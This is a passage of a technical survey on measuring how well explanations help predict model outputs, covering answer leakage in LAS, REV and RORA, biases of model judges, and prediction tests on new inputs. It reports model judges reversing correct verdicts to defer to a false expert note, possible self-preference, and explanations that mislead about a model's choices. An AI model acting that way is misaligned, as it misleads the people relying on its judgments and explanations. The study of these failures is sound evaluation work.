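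where p is the probability that the simulator gives to the target model's output. An explanation that states the answer can push both probabilities to 1, for a reward of 0.6. One that makes sense only next to the input might produce 0.95 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.66. But if it raised the first probability only to 0.8, the reward would be 0.54, and stating the answer would pay better. The penalty therefore discourages leaking only when the model can already write a very good explanation that doesn't leak.

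Training with this version was unstable. The other version used the logarithms of the same two probabilities, and it reduced the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2% for the multi-task rationalising model on common-sense questions. That model's LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, a change within the margin of error, even though the team had chosen the size of the penalty by its effect on LAS. Only one of the four changes in LAS under the logarithmic version was statistically significant. The multi-task reasoning model improved from −15.8 to −10.1 on inference, which was still far below zero. The team adds that joint training may pull the two models away from the way people use language, so that the explanations would work for the simulator but be less useful to a human reader.

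### Where the grouping fails

LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty and computing its average would require dividing by zero. Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when they added "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" to each explanation in a test set.

LAS is also imprecise when one group is nearly empty. In the invented example, each non-leaking item carries nine times the weight of a leaking one. If the simulator got two more of the ten non-leaking items right, LAS would rise from 0 to 10, while two more correct predictions in the leaking group would raise it by only about 1. This imprecision also affected the multi-task rationalising model, whose explanations nearly always leaked the answer on the inference items. On one set of those items, its LAS was 2.7 with a margin of error of 8.6.

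Another weakness is that an explanation that only states the answer keeps its full gain within the leaking group. In a test by Jiang and colleagues on ECQA, another set of common-sense questions with human explanations, bare statements such as "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" had a LAS of 0.506, compared with 0.365 for the human explanations. Equal weighting limits the influence of leaking explanations when there are plenty of others, but it cannot distinguish a leaking explanation with other content from one that only states the answer.

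The sorting in step 2 is also crude. The simulator can be right by luck, so if there are two equally common outputs, a meaningless explanation will land in the leaking group about half the time. And the test groups "I rejected this" with "This applicant missed three payments in a year", since a simulator could name the decision from either one. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measures separately whether any step openly draws a conclusion and whether the reasoning is enough to determine the answer without the question. A LAS test that recorded both could distinguish a stated answer from one that the reader has to infer.

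Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, tested LAS on explanations from a model that had not seen the item it was explaining. Each item paired a picture with a sentence, and the model explained whether the sentence fitted the picture. Its explanations had a LAS of 0.047 when it was given the picture, the sentence and the answer, and 0.068 when it was given only the answer. The answer-only explanations scored higher even though a model that sees neither the picture nor the sentence can do little more than write the kind of phrase that usually goes with the answer.

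Sia and colleagues proposed querying the target model again instead of training a simulator. Suppose the model accepts "The dog is barking at the girl", and the explanation includes "The dog is an animal". If the explanation is consistent with how the model works, the model should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". On this measure, explanations from the full input scored 0.126 and those from the answer alone scored −0.245. The method avoids the leak because the target model never reads the explanation. However, it works only for inference tasks and needs a language model to rewrite the sentences correctly.

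### REV: information beyond a restatement

LAS counts right and wrong predictions. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how much an explanation reduces a simulator's uncertainty compared with a restatement of the answer.

Their measure uses *conditional V-information*. "V" stands for a family of predictors, such as all the versions of a language model that training could produce. For any text, take the best predictor in the family and record the probability that it gives to the right answer. The negative logarithm of that probability is small when the predictor is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Its average over all items is the *V-entropy*, written H, which measures the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. The information that an explanation R adds about an answer Y, for a reader who already has the text B, is the drop in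 that uncertainty:

I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B)

V-information is restricted to a family of predictors so that it counts only the information those predictors can use. An encrypted answer contains full information about the answer in Shannon's sense, but its V-information is zero for predictors that cannot decrypt it.

Chen and colleagues use a *vacuous rationale* as B, a sentence that combines the question and the answer and adds nothing. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", B is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one model to predict the answer from B and another to predict it from B and the explanation. If the first gives the answer a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.9, the explanation's score is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.6, or about 0.41. An explanation that only restates the question and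 answer should add almost nothing to B and score close to zero.

On ECQA, vacuous rationales scored high on LAS and low on REV, and REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters. REV also helps explain the high leakage rate in e-SNLI. Human explanations there had an average REV of only 0.08, compared with 0.79 in ECQA, because most follow a template that goes with the label, such as "A implies B". A simulator can recognise the template without learning anything about the case.

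REV does not measure whether an explanation is true or whether the answer is correct. This matters less in an explanation test than elsewhere, because the target model's wrong outputs need explaining too.

The more serious problem is that B contains the answer. If a simulator can read it there, little uncertainty remains for a good explanation to remove. Jiang and colleagues encountered this problem on StrategyQA, the true-or-false questions described earlier. The words "The answer is True" (or "False") had a REV score of 0.147. Since those words give the answer, B must have left only about 0.147 of uncertainty, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The relevant facts listed by human annotators scored −0.038, so REV ranked the bare answer above them. The models that compute REV also receive the question only as part of B, not in its original form, and in another of the team's experiments an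 explanation that merely repeated the question scored 0.436.

### RORA: unlearning the leak

RORA goes back to the original question as the baseline and tries to remove the leak from the explanation. If X is the question and R_L the leaking part of the explanation, the aim is to measure

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, and R without R_L)

Blanking out the leaking words doesn't work, because the blanks can become cues. In "The horse did ____ carry him", the grammar suggests that the missing word is "not". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models learned to exploit such traces. Developers still use masking. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that generates users' search queries. Its developers masked every occurrence of the correct query before testing the value of the system's reasoning. A blank gives away less when the answer could be any search query than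 when it must be yes or no, but this masking would leave close paraphrases in the text.

RORA has three stages.

To find words that leak the answer, RORA trains a small, simple classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone. An attribution method then scores how much the classifier relied on each word, averaged over the whole dataset, and RORA marks the words that score above a threshold. The classifier is deliberately weak, on the theory that it cannot follow reasoning and has to depend on shortcuts.

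A language model rewrites the explanation by filling the marked places again, once for each possible answer. For example, one question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and its explanation might end "People can ride horses. The answer is True." The rewriting produces one copy that still says "True" and another that says "False". The fact about horses should survive in both copies, because the language model can predict it from the question. Both copies are paired with the same correct answer, so the final sentence no longer indicates which answer is correct.

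**Training the simulator to ignore the stated answer.** The simulator learns from all the copies together, under a penalty that grows if scaling its predictions up or down would improve its results on one set of copies. A simulator that relies on "The answer is True" does well on one set and badly on the other, so to do well on both it has to use what the copies share. The RORA score is the average gain in log-probability over a simulator that sees only the question.

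The StrategyQA results show how the scores handle an added or bare answer. Their scales differ, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

| Explanation | RORA | RORA without its safeguards | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Question and answer merged | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
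| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | undefined |

Without the three stages, the bare answer scores 0.673, close to the 0.69 needed to predict a fair coin toss with certainty, and adding the facts doesn't raise the score. With the three stages, the bare answer scores a third as much as the facts, and adding it to the facts changes their score by only 0.004. The difference was clearer with a larger simulator, DeBERTaV3-large, where the facts scored 0.381 and the bare answer 0.024.

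RORA also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last. The version of RORA without the safeguards produced the same order, so this agreement is weaker support for the safeguards than it seems. On individual items, RORA's scores correlated with the human judgments at 0.36, and REV's at 0.05.

If RORA's threshold is too high, the merged question and answer still get a substantial score, and if its penalty is too strong, all scores fall towards zero. RORA worked over a fairly wide range between these extremes, but the team could recognise that range because it had made the leaking explanations itself. Someone using RORA on new data could do the same by appending the answer to some good explanations and checking that their scores hardly change.

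An explanation that correctly names a simple, decisive cause could lose credit under RORA. In the loan example, if the bank's classifier rejects almost everyone with late payments, the words "late payments" predict a rejection by themselves. RORA's small classifier will mark them, the rewriting may replace them with something like "steady income" in the "approve" copy, and the simulator will learn to ignore both. Jiang and colleagues say that words marked by mistake usually survive the rewriting if they aren't strongly correlated with the answer, but in an explanation test, the best reasons may be strongly correlated with it.

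The risk is smaller on StrategyQA, where each question needs its own facts, than for a classifier that applies one rule to every case. RORA also predicts correct answers, so an evaluator testing explanations of a target model has to train RORA on that model's outputs instead.

### What small simulators can say about current models

The LAS, REV and RORA experiments used simulators that are tiny by current standards, and the researchers had to train them on explained examples. The absolute scores from these experiments do not carry over even to similar models. Chen and colleagues measured a REV score of 0.79 for the human explanations in ECQA with T5-Large, but Jiang and colleagues measured 0.28 with the smaller T5-Base.

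The raw gain will also be too high with a current model as the simulator, because any competent reader can copy a stated answer. LAS may become harder to use with a stronger model. The three authors who stood in for T5 could name the answer from 428 of the 600 explanations, compared with T5's 386. If a stronger language model also infers more from each explanation, the non-leaking group will contain fewer explanations and its average will be less reliable. RORA requires changing the simulator's weights, which an evaluator cannot do with a model available only through prompts.

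Poché and colleagues used four more recent language models as simulators, with no extra training. Explanations produced small gains with three of them, but the pattern reversed with Llama-3.1-8B. They recommend reporting each simulator's results separately. For any test that hides the class names, they also recommend adding a baseline that reveals only the label, so that a method gets credit only for beating that baseline.

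Much of the newer work on leakage studies *chain-of-thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) scores each step of this reasoning with nearly the same subtraction as REV, but uses the question alone as the baseline. A step that states the correct answer can therefore receive all the remaining credit.

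An evaluator can cut off a long chain of reasoning before the answer appears, an option that a one-sentence explanation doesn't offer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, split one model's reasoning into ten parts and gave a weaker model more and more of it. In one condition the weaker model had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

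On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, the weaker models that had to answer immediately were mostly copying. 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before that point, so the unfinished reasoning was often enough. The same text can therefore seem to supply only the answer or to supply useful reasoning, depending on whether the evaluator lets the reader continue reasoning. The team located the answer by searching for the correct number, which could also appear by chance in the middle of a calculation. Such chance matches would make the 94.5% figure too high and the 88.1% figure too low.

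The pattern was different on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro's exam-style questions, 64.4% of first successes came before the text stated the answer, even when the weaker model had to respond at once, probably because its training had often covered the subject. On ZebraLogic, whose puzzles have answers with many parts, 40.1% of first successes came before the complete answer had appeared, but by the time of a first success the text had revealed 82.8% of the parts on average. A check for only the complete answer would miss most of this leakage.

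Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a similar set-up to rank 12 models by how much their partial reasoning helps weaker ones. Because some models might rank highly just for stating the answer early, they recalculated the ranking using only the text before the first correct answer. Its correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.92. Early answers therefore affected the ranking but did not determine it.

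Removing every trace of the answer also has a drawback. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) covers reasoning that a model writes by starting from an outline and working backwards from a known answer. If the outline contains nothing relevant to the answer, it may be too generic to guide the reasoning, and the model can fall back on the known answer when it fills in the steps. The paper's method keeps coarse guidance in the outline and discourages concrete results.

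Cutting an explanation off just before it states the answer works only if the reasoning comes first. "I rejected this because of three late payments in one year" opens with the decision, so cutting it off there would leave no reasoning to test.

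## Having people or models rate explanations

LAS, REV and RORA all need a simulator and a large number of predictions. Asking a grader to score the explanation is much quicker. The grader usually sees the input, the target model's output and the explanation, and answers a question such as "How well does this explain the decision?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Graders can be crowd workers, experts or language models, which researchers call *model judges* in this role.

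The evaluator has nothing to check a rating against, so if a grader gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation a 5, the test won't expose the mistake. A simulator has to predict an output even when it relies on a cue, and the evaluator can compare that prediction with what the target model did.

### What crowd workers rewarded

Hase and colleagues tested whether ratings agree with their simulator's results. They took 200 examples from each of their two datasets and showed crowd workers five answers to each, with an explanation for every answer. A person had written one of the explanations and models had written the other four, and the workers saw them in shuffled order without labels. They rated how well each explanation showed why its writer had picked the answer. The team asked them to mark down explanations that only repeated the question or the answer, and to credit clear reasoning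 even if they would have chosen a different answer. The team collected 1,200 responses and kept 902 after screening out unreliable workers.

The strongest predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could name the answer from the explanation alone. In a regression on the simulator's results, doing so was associated with ratings 0.21 points higher on the common-sense questions and 0.27 points higher on the inference items. Answering correctly with both the input and the explanation was associated with smaller increases of 0.14 and 0.20 points, and of these two, only the 0.20 was statistically significant.

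An individual item's LAS score did not track its rating. Among common-sense explanations that leaked the answer, those that corrected the simulator's prediction had an average rating of 2.58, and those that made no difference averaged 2.65. Among non-leaking explanations, the averages were 2.28 and 2.40, respectively.

The leakage effect is small, and it does not prove that workers rewarded the leak itself, because specific and relevant explanations also tend to reveal the answer. It is also the largest effect only after the regression separates the simulator's overlapping results. In the plain averages for common-sense questions, leaking explanations scored 2.58 and the others 2.44, a smaller gap than the one between explanations with which the simulator succeeded (2.60) and those with which it failed (2.34). Noise in the simulator may partly explain the lack of a link between ratings and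 LAS, since its item scores agreed only weakly with the authors' own. Even so, the experiment does not support using ratings as a substitute for a prediction test.

### How an explanation or an opinion sways the grader

More recent experiments change one cue at a time and hold everything else fixed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls a judge *cue-invariant* if its decision and written reasons stay the same when only the cue changes. Most of these experiments have judges evaluate answers or completed tasks, so their effect sizes may not carry over exactly to ratings of explanations.

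Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 model judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers. With a plain justification of 80 to 100 words they rejected 29.7%, and with step-by-step reasoning 28.6%. They also rejected fewer right answers (12.6% with the plain justification, compared with 23.3% without an explanation). The explanations made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden most of the change.

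Two controls suggest that the judges responded to content supporting the particular answer. Stock phrases about "key visual elements" made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another item made them much stricter. Persuasive language added nothing when the team rewrote the explanations with 41 techniques, including threats and compliments, and how rhetorical a technique sounded did not correlate with how far it moved the judges. The average effect was about 20 points for open models. Of the six proprietary models, four became 4 to 13 points more lenient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna became stricter.

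*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) asked people to rate how plausible an answer was when shown an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, and compared the results with ratings collected without any argument. The arguments swayed the ratings of both people and language models.

Graders' views of an answer can also affect how they rate its explanation. In the crowd experiment, ratings were higher when the simulator could guess the output from the input alone (2.63 against 2.38 on common-sense questions, 3.24 against 2.90 on inference). This is consistent with workers preferring explanations of answers they expected, although the effect on common-sense questions was not significant in the regression. Such a preference would do the most harm where explanations matter most. For example, if the bank's classifier rejected an applicant whom any sensible person would approve, an accurate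 account of its reasons would look like a bad explanation.

Judges can defer to someone else's opinion even when evidence they collected themselves contradicts it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) tested four judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges assessed each case three times without a cue and three times with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. With the note, they reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In 67 to 75% of the cases where the two Claude judges changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

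Brown and colleagues then varied the note's wording. Telling the judge that there was a fault influenced it much more than asking it to check for the fault. "Definitely" had more effect than "might", and attributing the note to a domain expert had more effect than attributing it to an earlier model judge. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a meaningless note of equal length. An evaluator who shows graders an earlier score, or tells them that an expert wrote the explanation, risks influencing them in the same way.

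### Order, length and tone

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had model judges choose the better of two answers, then repeat the comparison with one cue added. To separate bias from chance, they also ran each original comparison twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between the two runs.

Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts beyond the number expected by chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for five judges from 2026. Other cues still have large effects on the newer judges. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer, without and with the cue.

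| Cue | Added to | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2026 judges (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant padding | Worse answer | 86 → 72 | 97 → 98 |
| Redundant padding | Better answer | 86 → 95 | 97 → 85 |
| Emotional tone | Worse answer | 87 → 82 | 97 → 99 |
| Emotional tone | Better answer | 87 → 71 | 97 → 30 |
| Invented citation | Worse answer | 59 → 47 | 67 → 89 |
| Invented citation | Better answer | 59 → 65 | 67 → 31 |

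GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and citations, while the newer judges penalised both. A test that added padding or citations only to the worse answer would therefore make the newer judges look unbiased, or even more accurate.

Clarity also mattered a lot in the padding and tone tests. Both answers were meant to be correct and complete, and differed mainly in how clearly they were written. Without any cue, the 2026 judges chose the clearer one 94 to 98% of the time. The drop to 30% probably overstates the effect of tone, because a model rewrote the answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the rewriting may also have made them less clear. Judges may also be right to penalise an invented citation.

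These experiments provide less evidence on whether judges prefer their own text. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models favour their own outputs, but did not test it. Brown and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed fewer correct verdicts than Claude Opus 4.7 on two datasets where Sonnet had done the work under review. They call this consistent with self-preference, though the two judges could differ for other reasons. Any such preference probably works through style rather than labels, because judges in *The Silent Judge* (2025) favoured a text labelled as human over one labelled as written by a language model.

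A judge's stated reasons are unlikely to reveal these influences. In the same study, GPT-4o favoured creative writing labelled as new over writing labelled as old, and swapping the labels shifted its choices by 16 points. None of the judges' written justifications cited a label as a reason. A later study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), found that judges did mention the label, but rarely.

### Fluent wording and useful content

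If graders reward clear writing, we need to know whether better writing makes an explanation more useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several ways of wording an explanation, using a prediction test instead of ratings. Three target models answered questions about short passages. For each of 1,204 question pairs, a simulator (GPT-5-mini) saw the first question and the target model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a second question about the same passage.

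Some explanations came from an attribution method that picked out the most influential sentence or word in the passage. Hong and Roth either inserted this evidence into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", or had another model rewrite it as one fluent sentence. The other explanations were rationales that the target models wrote before or after answering. The table gives the range across the three target models.

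| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (points) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Influential sentence in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 | 36 to 37 |
| Sentence and word in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 | 45 to 46 |
| Influential word in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 | 10 |
| Fluent rewriting of the evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 | 31 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 | 21 to 26 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 | 31 to 36 |

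The fluent version was far less useful than the stilted templates that quoted a sentence. Length does not explain the difference, since step-by-step reasoning was about as long as the rewritten text and helped about ten times as much.

The rewriting removed information as well as making the text more fluent, so this test does not isolate the effect of fluency. For example, one template quoted a full sentence about an engineer's 1804 method for reducing heating and cooling in an engine, but the rewritten version kept only his 1805 patent. The simulator's prompt did not include the passage, so a quoted sentence could help it answer the second question without providing any information about the target model. For one target model, Llama-3-8B, a randomly chosen sentence in the template raised the score by 4.5 points, while the fluent rewriting of the most influential evidence raised it by 1.7.

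Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was not specific to the target model. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's score by 24.0 points when the simulator was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. The study supports only the narrow conclusion that polishing the prose did not make up for lost content. Grading these explanations on polish would rank them differently than the simulator's scores would.

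### Countermeasures and their costs

Hiding the target model's answer stops graders from rating an explanation highly just because they agree with the answer. But it also prevents them from checking whether the explanation fits the answer, so an explanation that supports "approve" could get full marks when the model's answer was "reject". Hiding the answer also achieves little if the explanation states it.

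When graders can see the answer, the evaluator can ask them to work out their own first. Cai and colleagues tried this with ten judges and found that it increased the rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with giving judges a persuasive explanation and no such instruction. Telling judges to be conservative increased it by 25%, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 point for another, so evaluators have to test this instruction on the judge they plan to use. Brown and colleagues found that similar simple countermeasures reduced harmful reversals but also made judges discard helpful corrections.

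Matching lengths exactly means padding or cutting the explanations, which changes what is being evaluated. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) instead keeps only pairs in which one response is at most twice as long as the other. This discards data and may exclude the typical output of a method that writes long explanations. The remaining pairs can also still differ in how detailed the two responses are. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges tended to prefer the more informative of two answers. They scored above 65% when that preference was misleading in 32% of the pairs, but only slightly above chance when it was misleading in half.

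Randomising the order of the answers takes almost no effort and prevents position from favouring one method overall, but individual verdicts can still depend on the order, even when the judge is told to ignore it. Lukassen and colleagues gave this instruction to eight models that return a probability for each option instead of text, and swapping the answers still changed 8% to 24% of verdicts. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the position bias but takes twice as many queries.

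An evaluator can measure how much a cue affects a particular grader by comparing ratings of paired explanations that differ only in that cue. For example, the evaluator might take 50 explanations and write a more confident version of each. Writing and checking the pairs takes work, because a rewrite can easily change clarity or content too. The cue has to appear on both good and bad explanations, and the grader has to rate unchanged items more than once so that the evaluator can measure chance variation.

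Finally, an evaluator can plant explanations that deserve a low score. Hase and colleagues used ten from each dataset that contradicted the answer they were meant to explain, and dropped 298 of their 1,200 responses because they came from workers who rated these explanations too highly. Empty explanations such as "I rejected this after considering all relevant factors" serve the same purpose. Both kinds catch careless graders, but a grader who passes may still be unreliable. On average, empty explanations did not sway Cai and colleagues' judges, yet plausible explanations of wrong answers swayed most of them. A harder check would include a specific, well-written explanation that the evaluator knows to be false, such as one that cites late payments for a classifier built to use only postcodes.

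### When to use ratings

Ratings are the right tool when the evaluator wants to measure the reader's reaction. For example, a bank that wants to know whether applicants can follow its refusal letters should ask applicants.

Asking raters separate questions works better than asking for one overall score. Cai and colleagues had four people rate explanations for readability and, separately, for coherence, meaning whether they read as reasoning for the answer. Explanations taken from another item scored 4.08 out of 5 for readability but only 1.88 for coherence, while step-by-step reasoning written for the item scored 4.81 and 4.67. A single quality score would have hidden this difference. The sample was small, with 11 or 12 items of each kind, and the raters agreed more closely about readability than about coherence.

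A model judge is a weaker substitute for human raters when an evaluation measures what people find clear. Lukassen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to ratings of how helpful an explanation is to lay readers, where tone and style may matter more. Before using a model judge this way, an evaluator would need to compare its ratings with the intended readers' ratings of the same sample of explanations.

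## Testing an explanation on new inputs

Ratings show how readers react to an explanation. An evaluator can test whether the explanation tells them anything about the target model by asking them to predict the model's output on a different input. This also reduces leakage, because any answer given in the explanation is for the original input.

Suppose the bank's classifier rejected an applicant with three late payments, and the simulator has to predict its decision on someone with a much higher income and four late payments. The simulator can predict another rejection from the explanation "The classifier turns down anyone with more than two late payments in a year", but not from "I rejected this because it should be rejected".

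The original decision can still be a useful hint, as in the earlier example of two applicants with almost the same income. The evaluation therefore has to test the simulator with that decision alone and with both the decision and the explanation.

### Explaining some cases and testing on others

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One target model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

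In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs without referring back to the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The explanations covered only the study examples, so they could not contain the test answers. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output on an altered version of an input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

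The study compared five explanation methods and estimated each one's effect on each dataset and in each test. Only two of the 20 estimates were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. Explanations that showed the most similar typical case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

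Participants always saw the same material again before making their second set of predictions, which could have raised their scores even if the explanations did not help. This effect was probably small, since accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly with several methods. Participants' ratings of explanation quality did not predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test.

### Withdrawing the explanations before the test

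Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, attributed these unclear results to the small number of examples people can study. Instead of people, they used AI models as simulators and trained them on thousands of examples.

In one test of explanations, a simulator, called the "student", learns to predict the outputs of the target model, called the "teacher". Similarly, a prospective graduate student might study past applications and decisions to predict an admissions committee's future decisions. Knowing the committee's reasons for its past decisions might help, but new applications come without reasons. In the same way, the simulator sees explanations during training but not during the test. The score for a set of explanations is the accuracy of a simulator trained with them minus the accuracy of one trained on the same inputs and outputs alone.

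The team checked the method with explanations that only encoded the answer. The target model classified film reviews, and each explanation highlighted the first 10% of the words if the output was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. A simulator that could see these highlights during the test would get a perfect score. In the student and teacher design, the highlights usually had no effect or lowered accuracy. After 1,000 examples, one simulator reached 91.5% accuracy without explanations, 82.8% with the coded highlights and 93.9% with highlights based on the target model's attention weights. The coded highlights probably lowered accuracy because training pushed the simulator to concentrate on the highlighted words, which were just the opening of the review.

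The exception was an older, weaker type of simulator that learned to predict the highlights as a side task while it learned to predict the outputs. After 4,000 examples, it scored 71.1% without explanations, 77.4% with the coded highlights and 75.8% with random ones. The side task seems to have helped regardless of what the highlights contained, although most of the advantage had disappeared by 8,000 examples. Evaluators who use this design should therefore compare real explanations with random ones as well as with none.

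Highlights that people had marked in reviews did improve a simulator's accuracy, from 75.5% to 81.5% after 600 examples, and accuracy fell as the team removed more of the marks. Results with human simulators were again unclear. In a study of 30 crowd workers, those who had studied random highlights predicted 75% of new outputs correctly, compared with 69% for attention highlights and 68% for LIME, but none of these differences was significant.

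The design blocks the leak, but it measures how well a large set of explanations teaches a model's general behaviour. A bank employee reviewing one refused application has only one explanation, and a reason that applies only to that applicant may help the employee a lot even if it is nearly useless as training data.

### Predicting related answers from one explanation

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023; not the team that developed REV) tested individual explanations written by language models. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model, even though the answer is wrong.

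For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. Human judges decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and the team discarded questions for which it implied none. On StrategyQA, about 59% of the questions remained. The explanation's *precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the target model gave the implied answer. In one case that lowered precision, GPT-4 explained that a BLT might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country seldom eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find there.

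On StrategyQA, precision ranged from 77% to 84% across two target models and two styles of explanation. Chen and colleagues considered this low for questions with only two possible answers, but they did not measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanations. If people could already get 75% right, a precision of 80% would be a gain of only 5 points.

To check that precision falls when explanations are bad, the team made the target model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that the test can detect an explanation for an answer the model didn't choose, but not that judges use the reasoning. Such an explanation also reveals which answer it supports, so a judge who merely carried that answer over to the new question would do badly too.

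Discarding questions means an explanation can score high on precision by implying very little, so the team also scored *generality*, which is higher when the remaining questions differ more from one another. Precision was almost unrelated to generality. It was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, with a correlation of about 0.02.

### Normalized simulatability gain

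Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline. They wrote short descriptions of records from six public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and income, and also used a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The target model chose between two answers for one case and explained its choice. Five AI simulators then predicted its answer to a second case. In the six datasets, the two cases differed in at most two features.

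Each simulator made two predictions. For the baseline, it saw the first case, the target model's answer to it, and the second case. For the other prediction, it also saw the explanation. The simulator knew the original answer both times, so an explanation that only restated it would earn no credit.

The team reports the *normalized simulatability gain*, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

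normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized gain is the fraction of a simulator's mistakes that explanations remove. If explanations raise its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, it makes 14 mistakes per 100 predictions instead of 20, so the normalized gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. The same 6-point rise from 0.50 would be a normalized gain of only 0.12. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative score means that the explanations made the simulator less accurate.

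The study covered 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 target models, from small open models to leading models of January 2026 such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Normalized gains ranged from 11% to 37%. In the Qwen 3 family they rose steadily with size, from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. The five simulators produced broadly similar rankings of the target models.

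The average normalized gain varied widely by topic: it was 43% on a diabetes dataset and 6% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B had a normalized gain of −30%, so a reader would have predicted that model better without them.

Mayne and colleagues also found that all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the target model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, rather than swerve into four women crossing on a red signal. It explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The team calls such explanations "highly misleading", but the count can include cases that all five simulators also got wrong before reading the explanation, so some may simply have been hard to predict.

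### Why the baseline needs the original answer

The appendix to the same study uses a different baseline, in which the simulator sees only the second case. This compares a simulator that has no information about the target model's behaviour with one that sees the model's answer to a similar case and the explanation. Explanations from all six Qwen 3 models still appeared to help.

But the order of the models changed. The smallest one, Qwen3-0.6B, had the lowest normalized gain in the main experiment and the highest in this one. It gives almost the same answer to every case in a dataset, so one answer reveals a lot about the next. Under this baseline, the gain attributed to the explanation includes the gain from seeing the original answer.

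### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation may improve a simulator's predictions, even over the proper baseline, without containing information specific to the target model. For example, any sensible discussion of heart disease might help a simulator predict any competent model's diagnoses.

Mayne and colleagues tested this with a swapped-explanation control, replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. They also excluded simulators from the explaining model's family, in case a simulator had an advantage with models from its own family. The table gives the normalized gain for the three strongest models in each family. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

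| Target model family | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
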